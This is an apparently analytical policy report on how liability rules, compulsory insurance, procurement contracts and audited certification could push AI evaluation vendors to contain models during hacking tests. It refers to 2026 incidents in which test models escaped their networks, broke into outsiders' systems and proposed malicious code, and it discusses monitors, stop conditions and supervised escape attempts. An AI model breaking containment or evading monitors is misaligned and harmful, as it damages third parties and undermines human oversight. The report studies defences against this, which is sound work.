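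Raising damages to make up for untraced failures could give vendors more reason to hide failures. If every identified vendor had to pay 8/3 times the $16 million harm, one that reported its own failure would owe $42.7 million for certain. Courts could instead charge that amount only to vendors that hid a failure, and $16 million to those that reported promptly. With a three-in-eight chance of discovery, hiding and reporting would then have the same expected cost. A slightly higher multiplier would make reporting cheaper for a vendor that could pay the higher damages.

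In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend increasing transparency by giving third-party evaluators safe harbours, which are rules that protect people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In AI research, a safe harbour commonly means that a developer may not sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its model in good faith.

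Such protection need not harm outsiders, because it covers disputes between evaluators and developers. But complete immunity from outsiders' claims would return the vendor in the worked example to spending $100,000 on containment. Good faith is also a poor condition for immunity, since a vendor can sincerely want to make AI safer and still forget to check its network.

A narrower safe harbour could protect only vendors that followed specified containment practices. It would work like a negligence standard that vendors know in advance, so they would be less tempted to be overcautious. But the list of practices may fall behind the abilities of new models, and a vendor that had satisfied the list would have no further reason to improve.

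### Combining liability with regulation

A regulator can require a vendor to take precautions before anyone is harmed, even if the vendor could never pay damages. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible for harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

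Vendors know more than a regulator about their own scenarios and networks, which is a reason to rely on liability. The case for regulation is that victims may never discover a break-in, and the vendor may be unable to pay for the damage from a large one.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that it is often best to use liability and regulation together. In his model, the regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets the same minimum safety standard for all of them. Liability then gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed that standard.

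The worked example extends to two vendors. Each vendor loses $2 million per failure. Outsiders lose $2.5 million per failure at the low-risk vendor and $16 million per failure at the high-risk vendor. Victims trace half of all failures, and both vendors can pay in full.

| Policy | Low-risk vendor spends | High-risk vendor spends | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $155,000 | $347,000 | $1.66m |
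| The best single minimum, without liability | $374,000 | $374,000 | $1.70m |
| Strict liability with a $200,000 minimum | $200,000 | $347,000 | $1.65m |
| Ideal spending by each | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1.60m |

Without liability, the regulator has to choose a minimum that is too high for the low-risk vendor and too low for the high-risk one. If vendors are also liable for harm, the regulator can set a lower minimum to correct the low-risk vendor's spending and rely on liability to control the high-risk vendor.

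The advantage disappears if liability is too weak. If neither vendor could lose more than $8 million, the high-risk vendor would respond to strict liability by spending only $216,000. A $374,000 minimum for both vendors would then be better than strict liability combined with a $200,000 minimum. The regulator would also need to check that vendors complied, and a vendor could meet a spending requirement without testing the network connection.

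## Insurance as a price on poor containment

Liability insurance pays the damages that a company owes to other people, so an insurer has a reason to charge careless vendors more. Like a regulator, the insurer can inspect a vendor's network before a test harms anyone, but the insurer loses money if it inspects badly.

### How an insurer would price containment

The insurer first assesses the vendor, perhaps asking which routes connect the test machines to the internet, who checks those routes, and whether anyone watches the runs live. It then estimates the chance of a containment failure and the damages that would follow, and multiplies the two to get the fair premium, which is the price that just covers expected claims. Real premiums are higher because they also pay for the insurer's staff, reserves and profit. If better containment lowers the premium, the vendor saves money every year, including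 the many years when no test would have gone wrong.

The policy can also impose conditions, such as requiring the vendor to confirm before every run that its test machines cannot open a public website. After a failure, the insurer investigates and pays the outsiders, but it may refuse if the vendor broke the conditions. If the vendor can't pay them either, the outsiders bear the loss, so a compulsory scheme might make the insurer pay first and then recover the money from the vendor.

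*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds deductibles, coaching and safety research to the list of insurers' tools. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Callegaro and colleagues note that a small firm may leave prevention to its insurer or to a security company working with it.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, since a vendor has less reason to prevent a loss that its insurer will cover. Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, argues that insurers are most likely to overcome this for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Customers do little to discipline a company over such accidents, and companies tend to be overconfident about them.

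The failures of 2026 were far from catastrophic, but they mostly harmed people who were not customers. The threat of damages has little effect on a vendor that wrongly believes its network is sealed, but an insurer that asked for proof might have found the open connection.

### Why insurance depends on liability

A vendor that is not liable for outsiders' losses has no reason to insure against them. In the worked vendor example, it could insure its own $2 million loss, but the insurer would have no more reason than the vendor to consider the outsiders' $16 million loss. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* raised this objection to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

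Weak liability also weakens the incentive that insurance creates. Where courts do not make vendors pay for purely economic losses, insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of those losses, so even a premium that perfectly tracked a vendor's care would give the vendor no reason to prevent them.

Liability also does not guarantee that vendors will buy insurance. A strictly liable vendor that can lose at most $8 million has a total expected cost of $700,000 a year. Full insurance at a fair price would raise that total to at least $1.1 million, because the premium would pay for damages that the vendor could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. A vendor that considers only its expected cost will therefore not buy full insurance unless the law or a client requires it.

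### The worked example with compulsory cover

Suppose the law makes the vendor strictly liable and requires it to insure the whole $16 million. If the insurer can observe the vendor's containment, it charges $16 million multiplied by the chance of a failure at that level of containment. Better containment then lowers the premium by as much as it lowers outsiders' expected losses. The vendor spends $500,000 on containment, which is the best amount for society, and the fair premium is about $533,000.

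If the insurer cannot observe containment, the premium is the same whatever the vendor does. The vendor has only its own $2 million at stake, so it spends $100,000 on containment and has a 10 per cent chance of a failure. The insurer has to charge $1.6 million to break even.

The table compares these results with strict liability alone for a vendor that can lose at most $8 million. It also includes a policy under which the vendor pays the first $6 million of outsiders' claims.

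| Arrangement | Vendor spends | Chance of failure | Fair premium | Total expected cost to everyone | Outsiders receive after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $300,000 | 5% | None | $1.2m | $6m |
| Full cover; insurer cannot observe containment | $100,000 | 10% | $1.6m | $1.9m | $16m |
| Cover with a $6m deductible; insurer cannot observe containment | $300,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $1.2m | $16m |
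| Full cover; insurer observes containment | $500,000 | 3.3% | $533,000 | $1.1m | $16m |

Compulsory insurance can make failures more common if the insurer cannot observe containment. In that case, full cover doubles the chance of a failure compared with liability alone, although it fully compensates outsiders. A $6 million deductible restores the vendor's incentive, but only if the vendor can still pay it when the claim arrives.

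An insured vendor has good reason to let the insurer inspect it. In the example, the vendor's total costs are about $800,000 a year lower if the insurer can observe its containment, so an inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that. A developer that bears little of the outsiders' loss would gain much less from the same inspection.

A premium discount can improve containment even if the insurer can verify only some of the vendor's precautions. Suppose the insurer can verify only whether the vendor has installed a specific $500,000 set of controls. Installing them instead of spending $100,000 on controls would leave the vendor about $267,000 worse off before any change in its premium, so a discount larger than that would persuade it to do so. The insurer could afford a discount of up to $1.07 million. But insurers, like courts, would find it easier to verify network isolation than careful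 reading of transcripts.

### When careful vendors pay for careless ones

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose five vendors spend $500,000 each on containment and five spend $100,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. To break even, it has to charge each vendor the average of the two fair premiums, about $1.07 million. The careful vendors would then pay twice their expected claims. If cover is voluntary and they can afford to pay claims themselves, they will leave, and the insurer will have to raise the premium to $1.6 million for the careless vendors who remain.

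Compulsory insurance keeps careful vendors in the insurance market but doesn't stop them from becoming careless. Each would pay the average premium whatever it spent on containment, so it could save about $267,000 a year by cutting its containment budget to $100,000.

Competition could lead insurers to charge careful vendors less. An insurer that inspected vendors could offer the careful ones cover for, say, $700,000, and win their business from a rival that charged every vendor the average price. However, there are few evaluation vendors, so the insurer would have to recover the cost of learning how to inspect them from a handful of customers.

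*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this lack of information as the main obstacle to insuring AI in general. CSIS argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, which makes moral hazard and adverse selection hard to price.

### Claims that arrive together

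Insurers rely on most of their customers not having losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers ten vendors, each with a 3.3 per cent chance per year of a $16 million claim. It expects to pay $5.3 million a year. If the failures are independent, $32 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99 per cent of years.

Suppose that all ten vendors use the same sandbox software, and that a flaw in it makes them all fail at once. Average claims are still $5.3 million a year, but the insurer needs a reserve of $160 million to survive a year in which this happens. If investors require an extra return of 10 per cent a year on that reserve, this adds $1.6 million to each vendor's annual premium, compared with $320,000 if failures were independent.

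AI makes such clusters more likely. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND that identifies several ways claims can accumulate. Attackers can exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, many businesses can depend on the same model, and a court ruling can make a common practice unlawful for many companies at once. A ruling that testers are strictly liable for break-ins could have this last effect on evaluation vendors.

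A single vendor with several clients can also produce a cluster, as Irregular did. Policies often apply deductibles and limits separately to each event, so the argument over whether Irregular had one incident or several could decide who pays. With a $6 million deductible, a vendor facing $16 million in claims would pay $6 million if the claims counted as one event, but the full $16 million if they counted as four $4 million events.

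### Setting a price with little data

Ten vendors, each with a 3.3 per cent annual chance of a containment failure, would together have one failure every three years on average. An insurer would need about 30 years to see ten claims, and by then the models and containment methods would have changed many times.

If the insurer misjudges the risk, its premium can give the vendor the wrong incentive. Suppose the insurer thinks a vendor without precautions has a 5 per cent yearly risk, but the vendor knows the real figure is 20 per cent. Even if the insurer observes the vendor's precautions perfectly, the vendor will spend only about $246,000 on them. The insurer will collect about $231,000 a year in premiums but pay claims averaging $924,000. After a few claims, it may raise the price sharply or stop selling cover.

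The size of the losses is also hard to predict. CSIS cites losses from false or fabricated AI content ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case over Air Canada's chatbot, to the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, answers about AI risk mostly reflected opinion rather than data.

Developers' secrecy makes the problem worse. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not judge powerful models because their release was restricted. Evaluation vendors are among the few outside organisations that know what these models can do, but they would have a conflict of interest if an insurer relied on their assessments to price the vendors' own policies.

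### Have cyber insurers made companies safer?

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the closest established market. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) found that insurers often require minimum security standards before they offer cover, warn customers about new threats, and send experts after a breach. According to a summary by the report's publisher, the Geneva Association, 76 per cent of companies in one survey had increased their security spending to apply for insurance.

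The Geneva Association is an organisation of insurance companies, but it also acknowledges serious limits to insurance in its report. Most insurers see little of their customers' internal security, so they struggle to tell good risks from bad ones. Customers often don't use the insurer's preventive services, partly because they fear that sharing information will raise their premiums. The survey shows that insurance can prompt spending, but not how much that spending reduced the risk.

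*MythBusters*, a study by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen, found no evidence that buying insurance made companies more likely to suffer a ransomware attack. The researchers used more than a decade of data on Marsh clients with annual revenue below $1 billion, and compared companies whose risks had followed similar trends before some of them bought insurance.

The study is mildly reassuring about moral hazard, but it measured how often attacks happened, not how good each company's security was. Better security and greater carelessness could have cancelled each other out, or insurance could have had little effect on either. Marsh also earns money by arranging insurance.

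Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). As CSIS describes their research, cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. The insurers' requirements were often shallow and poorly enforced, and their willingness to reimburse ransoms arguably helped to finance criminals. CSIS accepts this criticism but thinks AI insurers could do better with auditable standards and shared incident data.

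Cyber insurers seem able to get customers to adopt some basic protections, but there is little proof that they price security accurately. That success may not carry over to containment. A cyber policy covers many of the customer's own losses, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that lost business is commonly the largest part of a claim. Companies already have a reason to prevent such losses, but an evaluation vendor needs an incentive to protect third parties.

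### Compulsory insurance for Texas drillers

Better evidence on harm to outsiders comes from oil and gas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that required producers to buy private insurance for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. Before the law, some small producers were judgment-proof, as vendors with few assets may be.

Boomhower used Texas administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded to the law. It should have affected small producers more, because they were more likely to lack the money to pay for serious damage. Their environmental results improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest came from expensive operations that may have cost society more than they were worth.

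According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the insurers set premiums by risk, judging it from a producer's ability to pay for damage and its history of safe operation. The Texas law therefore resembled the version of the worked example in which the insurer can observe at least some of the vendor's care. An AI evaluation vendor, however, may have a clean record only because nobody has looked through its transcripts.

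The move to larger firms would also affect AI testing differently from Texas oil production. If small vendors closed and their clients moved to one large competitor, more developers would depend on the same network, and insurers would be more likely to receive many claims at once. Some small evaluators also do work that makes released models safer, whereas Texas may have been better off without some of its most expensive oil. A compulsory scheme could pay part of small evaluators' premiums, as long as they still saved money by improving their containment.

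### The AI insurance market in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the cover for hacking that they once provided without having priced it. According to Hinton, RAND found that silent policies were still the largest group in September 2026. An insurer may still pay a claim under a silent policy, but a dispute is more likely.

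Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry, wrote three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage under a separate part of the policy for products and completed work.

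CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it; AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms.

These exclusions may matter less to an evaluation vendor than they seem to. ISO had already removed many digital losses from general liability policies in the 2000s and 2010s, so those policies might not have paid for stolen credentials or a damaged database. A vendor would depend more on cyber insurance, or on errors and omissions cover, which pays for mistakes in professional work.

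The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Since an evaluation vendor's whole business is running AI models, this would leave it with almost no useful cover. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

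Specialist insurers sell cover for some of the risks that others exclude. Munich Re pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla covers failures such as false outputs, with a limit of $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Either limit would be enough for the outsiders' $16 million loss in the worked example, but not for their $160 million loss in the more severe case.

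AIUC links its insurance to a security standard, AIUC-1. To become certified, a company submits its AI agents to an audit of policies and technical safeguards. The assurance firm LRQA, an AIUC partner, says the process includes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The standard covers problems such as hallucinations and attempts to trick an agent into misbehaving. Passing such tests would be little evidence that a vendor had isolated the network on which it ran somebody else's model.

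A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor its customers' AI agents continuously, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. It had raised $10 million by October 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is closest to the version of the example in which the insurer observes care. In a hacking test, though, Harbor would face the same monitoring difficulty as Irregular.

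### Cover for evaluation vendors

No insurer appears to have announced a policy designed for AI evaluation vendors, or a change to any vendor's premium or conditions after the summer's break-ins. Irregular does not appear to have disclosed whether it had insurance that would pay the affected outsiders.

The break-ins did lead insurers to reconsider their ordinary cyber policies. Claims Journal reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing how their wording applied to autonomous AI. Insurers were mostly clarifying existing cover rather than adding exclusions, although some were discussing exclusions for events that affect many companies at once. ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, but it confirmed this on 10 July, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents.

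It is unclear whether existing insurance policies would pay for a test that went wrong. In September 2025, Erin Kenneally asked whether a company's network security policy would cover lawsuits over unauthorised access by its own AI agents. Hinton (2026) points out in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* that Anthropic's incidents have made this a practical question. CSIS adds that the answer could depend on whether the policy defines "user" to include an AI agent.

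Outsiders may be better insured than the vendor that harms them. QBE says its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident when AI causes it, so a company with such a policy could probably claim after a model broke into its database. An insurer that pays a victim can often then sue whoever caused the loss. Insurers could combine many claims too small to be worth pursuing individually, which would give vendors more reason to take care. They would first have to identify the vendor responsible.

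Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover much of the liability and specialist cover will grow as cyber insurance did. That may be true of common business uses with thousands of potential customers, but the few evaluation vendors are a much less attractive market for insurers.

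Trout proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against the catastrophic risks they create, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would not let developers meet this requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries. Evaluation vendors could form a similar mutual. With ten equal members, one $16 million claim would cost each $1.6 million. That would give them good reason to inspect one another, and they would have the expertise to do it well. But they are also competitors with confidential clients, and a flaw they all shared could bankrupt the mutual.

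Developers could instead insure the tests they commission from vendors. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, far more than any specialist policy would offer a vendor. If such a policy covered vendors' tests, the insurer could exclude those run by vendors with poor containment.

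## Procurement standards and certification

An insurer can refuse to cover a vendor with poor containment, and a developer can refuse to hire one. The developer has more leverage, because it signs a contract with the vendor before testing starts and controls access to the model. Its containment requirements will depend on what it stands to lose.

### Writing containment into a contract

The contract should define the scope of the test by listing the addresses the model may attack and forbidding everything else. A list of addresses is safer than a company name because a real company may share the name. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that the model's instructions also state these limits.

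The contract can require proof of isolation before each run. A script on the test machine tries to open several public websites, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. The script should also confirm that it can reach the developer's model, because otherwise a crashed script would make an open network look isolated. The vendor sends the results to the developer, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's word. This check would probably have revealed Irregular's open connection before the first run.

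It would not have stopped OpenAI's models, which made their own way out. Anthropic asks for a supervised escape attempt, which could reveal such an opening. Logan Kelly, summarising Anthropic's rules on Waxell's website, adds that the attempt should be long because real evaluations run thousands of times. A model that finds an opening once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it in 100.

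For tests that need internet access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend an allowlist of the only destinations the model may reach and a monitored gateway that carries all the traffic. But an allowlist that included GitHub would not by itself have stopped the model in AISI's test from proposing malicious code there. To prevent that, the gateway would also have to block the model from posting anything while still letting it download files.

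Live monitoring is useful only if the contract specifies what happens after an alert. Anthropic's monitors can block an action, end the run and alert a person, according to Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape*. Ending the run at every alert would be impractical, because a monitor that wrongly flagged one action in 1,000 would end about 360 runs in a job with 2,000 runs of 200 actions each. A better contract would require the vendor to end a run automatically when traffic heads for a forbidden address and to send ambiguous cases to an engineer.

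A vendor should not lose money for halting an evaluation run when containment is in doubt. If the developer pays only for completed runs, each halt reduces the vendor's fee. The contract can avoid this by paying for interrupted runs and extending the deadline.

The contract should set a deadline for reporting incidents. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its incident, and a contract could require notice within 24 hours. The clause should also cover near misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. An open connection that no model has used yet would count. Vendors with several clients also need permission to warn all of them about a shared fault without revealing whose model exposed it.

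Audit rights let the developer check whether the vendor is keeping its promises. Suppose, as in the lemons example, that a vendor saves $60,000 per test by being careless. If an inspection always catches carelessness and the vendor then forfeits a $300,000 fee, the developer has to inspect more than one test in five to make carelessness unprofitable. Inspectors should choose tests at random and arrive unannounced, since a vendor that knows the date can close the network just for that day.

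### Why developers may ask for too little

In the worked vendor example, a containment failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $16 million. If the developer expects to reimburse outsiders for $2.5 million of their loss through settlements, the vendor and developer together stand to lose $4.5 million. A contract between them is likely to reflect only that amount, leaving out the $13.5 million that outsiders still bear.

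| Whose losses count | Containment budget | Chance of failure | Cost to vendor and developer | Outsiders' expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's | $100,000 | 10% | $550,000 | $1.35m |
| The vendor's and developer's | $200,000 | 6.7% | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Everyone's | $500,000 | 3.3% | $650,000 | $450,000 |

Raising the budget from $100,000 to $200,000 would leave the vendor about $33,000 worse off and save the developer about $83,000. Both would therefore gain if the developer paid the vendor an extra fee between those amounts. They will not agree to spend $500,000, because that would cost them a combined $150,000 more a year, even though outsiders would gain $450,000.

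*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) was published in May 2026, before the Irregular break-ins came to light. It suggests that people who thought carefully about these contracts were concerned mainly with the developer's losses. The framework drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

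The framework lists seven categories of security risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure of secrets, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. None covers harm the model does to outsiders during a test. The experts did consider evaluators' access to network connections and tools that run code, but the dangers they listed were mostly ways for an attacker to reach the model or keep access to the system.

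Hurel and colleagues recommend contract clauses on intellectual property, data destruction, breach notification and the expiry of access, along with a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before it receives access. That assessment could easily cover the routes from the test machines to the internet, but an assessor who followed their framework closely would be looking for ways into the evaluator's systems.

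This supports the prediction that clients' secrets will get better protection than outsiders' systems. It is weaker evidence than signed contracts would be, because the project set out to study the risks of giving evaluators access, but the contracts are confidential.

### Government buyers and common rules

A government that buys AI models can ask for more than a private customer would, because the potential victims include its own citizens and businesses. Brundage and colleagues propose making audits of frontier AI a condition of public procurement, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A similar condition could cover containment. In the example, the vendor and developer would accept the $500,000 budget if the government's business earned them more than $150,000 a year in profit.

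The government usually buys the model and has no contract with the vendor that tested it. To bind the vendor, it would need a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Such clauses would not reach developers that sell little to governments. An official who mainly wants to protect the department's data might also write another contract about stolen secrets.

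A rule requiring every developer to use proper containment would reduce the pressure to skip it in order to release sooner. Suppose containment saves each of two developers $100,000 in expected losses but delays release by two days, and a developer that releases two days after its rival loses $400,000 of profit to that rival. A developer that adopts containment alone loses $300,000 overall, so neither does. If a rule delays both, neither takes sales from the other, and each gains $100,000.

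*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. An evaluation vendor might count as a user, but a law should name vendors explicitly. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the vendor controlled the network, and the vendor could argue that the rule didn't apply to it.

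### Containment standards in 2026

OpenAI promised in August to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover scope, requests for internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notice of incidents, which is almost everything a good contract needs. OpenAI does not appear to have published the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether its contracts have changed.

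Anthropic published a list of practices from its review on 31 August. The list is the clearest public example of a buyer setting containment terms, but it does not specify the penalty for breaking them or who covers the extra cost of meeting them.

AISI has rebuilt its own test environment. Its sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation, and after its July incident AISI added that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Staff must now justify any internet access they grant. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations before resuming most of them around the start of October.

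AISI's guidance does not bind commercial vendors. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The American guidance does cover evaluators' own security. It recommends that organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents build ways to stop a run quickly, rehearse their response to an incident, verify and strengthen containment before restarting after one, and create a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could have helped the companies in the Irregular cases, provided that they noticed the intrusion and knew whom to contact.

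Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November on the government's cybersecurity website. It applies to tests in which a model has tools, credentials or network access, or runs with reduced safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown procedures tested in advance. It also warns against relying solely on prompts, such as instructions to stay within bounds, or on a model's built-in safeguards.

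Illinois has passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The requirement does not apply directly to evaluation vendors that build no frontier models, but an auditor could still ask how a developer supervises its outside tests and demand the isolation records for a sample of them.

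The law may also create more work that needs containment, because an auditor that runs its own hacking tests faces the same containment problem as Irregular. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, could have the same effect.

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Does it cover containment by evaluators? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
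| Anthropic's testing practices | Anthropic's outside testers | Yes | Published in August; set by the buyer |
| OpenAI's review | OpenAI and its outside testers | Yes, as announced | No published result known |
| AISI's sandboxing guidelines | Organisations running evaluations | Yes | Guidance |
| American key practices | Organisations training or evaluating AI agents | Yes | Voluntary |
| Australian guidance | Organisations testing AI for cyber capabilities | Yes | Guidance |
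| Irregular's white paper | AI evaluators and developers | Yes, as announced | No publication date announced by early November |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Not directly | Law; audits from 2028 |

Industry groups could turn this guidance into a common standard. Hurel and colleagues suggest working through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates developers, and the new AI Evaluator Forum. In May they found no shared international standard even for giving evaluators access to models. A standard would help buyers more if an independent organization certified that vendors met it, but certification schemes have failed before.

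### Certificates that attract the wrong sellers

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether websites that displayed a trust seal deserved it. He compared the certification status of roughly half a million popular sites with their safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

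Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known seal provider, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without its seal. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so commercial sites' greater tendency to seek seals does not fully explain it. Sites certified by BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

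Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, whereas a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier checks very little, dubious sites get certified. TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned privacy policies, so some sites may have met its rules and still sent spam. Similarly, an AI vendor's certificate for good data protection could falsely reassure a buyer who wanted to know about containment.

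In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

High fees alone would not deter careless vendors. Suppose a containment certificate lets a vendor charge $80,000 more per test, and applying costs $40,000. A careless vendor that runs ten tests a year could gain $800,000, so it would profit on average from applying if it had more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. To deter careless vendors, the certifier has to make them very likely to fail, and it has less reason to do so if it depends on applicants for its income.

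### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator to change auditors' incentives. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

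The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit for particulates. The ordinary auditors reported that only 7 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems told the truth more often under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reduction.

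The random assignment of factories makes this strong evidence that the package worked. It is less clear how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Copying only the central fund might not produce the same result.

### Who could pay a containment auditor

Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend disclosing financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors. A nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

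Anthropic set a similar condition in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A commercial vendor with only a few large customers would find this condition hard to meet.

Applying the Gujarat system to containment would require a fund that neither vendors nor developers control. For example, a 2 per cent levy on 100 tests a year, each costing $300,000, would raise $600,000, enough for 30 inspections at $20,000 each. An independent body could assign 25 inspections to auditors at random and use the other five to check their work. In those checks, a second inspector could try to reach the internet from the same test machine, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

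AI evaluation vendors and people qualified to inspect them are both few, so a randomly assigned inspector would often be a rival or a former colleague. A repeat inspection also could not show how carefully an engineer had read the previous month's transcripts.

Gujarat's factories also knew that honest reports would reach a regulator that could punish them. Even an accurate containment audit may change nothing if it goes only to a developer that bears little of the loss to outsiders. The auditor could instead report serious faults to a public authority, which is a matter for disclosure rules.

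### How checklists go stale

A rule that suits one generation of models can become dangerous with the next, as AISI's policy of open internet access did. If a certificate had been based on that policy, buyers would have known that AISI met the standard, but the standard would have been out of date.

In the worked example, a vendor that spends $500,000 on containment has a 3.3 per cent chance of failure when the risk without precautions is 20 per cent. If better models raise that risk to 80 per cent, the vendor's chance of failure rises to 13.3 per cent. Its certificate would still be valid, even though it would now be more likely to fail than an uncertified vendor that spent only $100,000 was when the standard was written.

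Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A containment certificate could lapse when the vendor changes its network, receives a much more capable model or allows a new kind of internet access.

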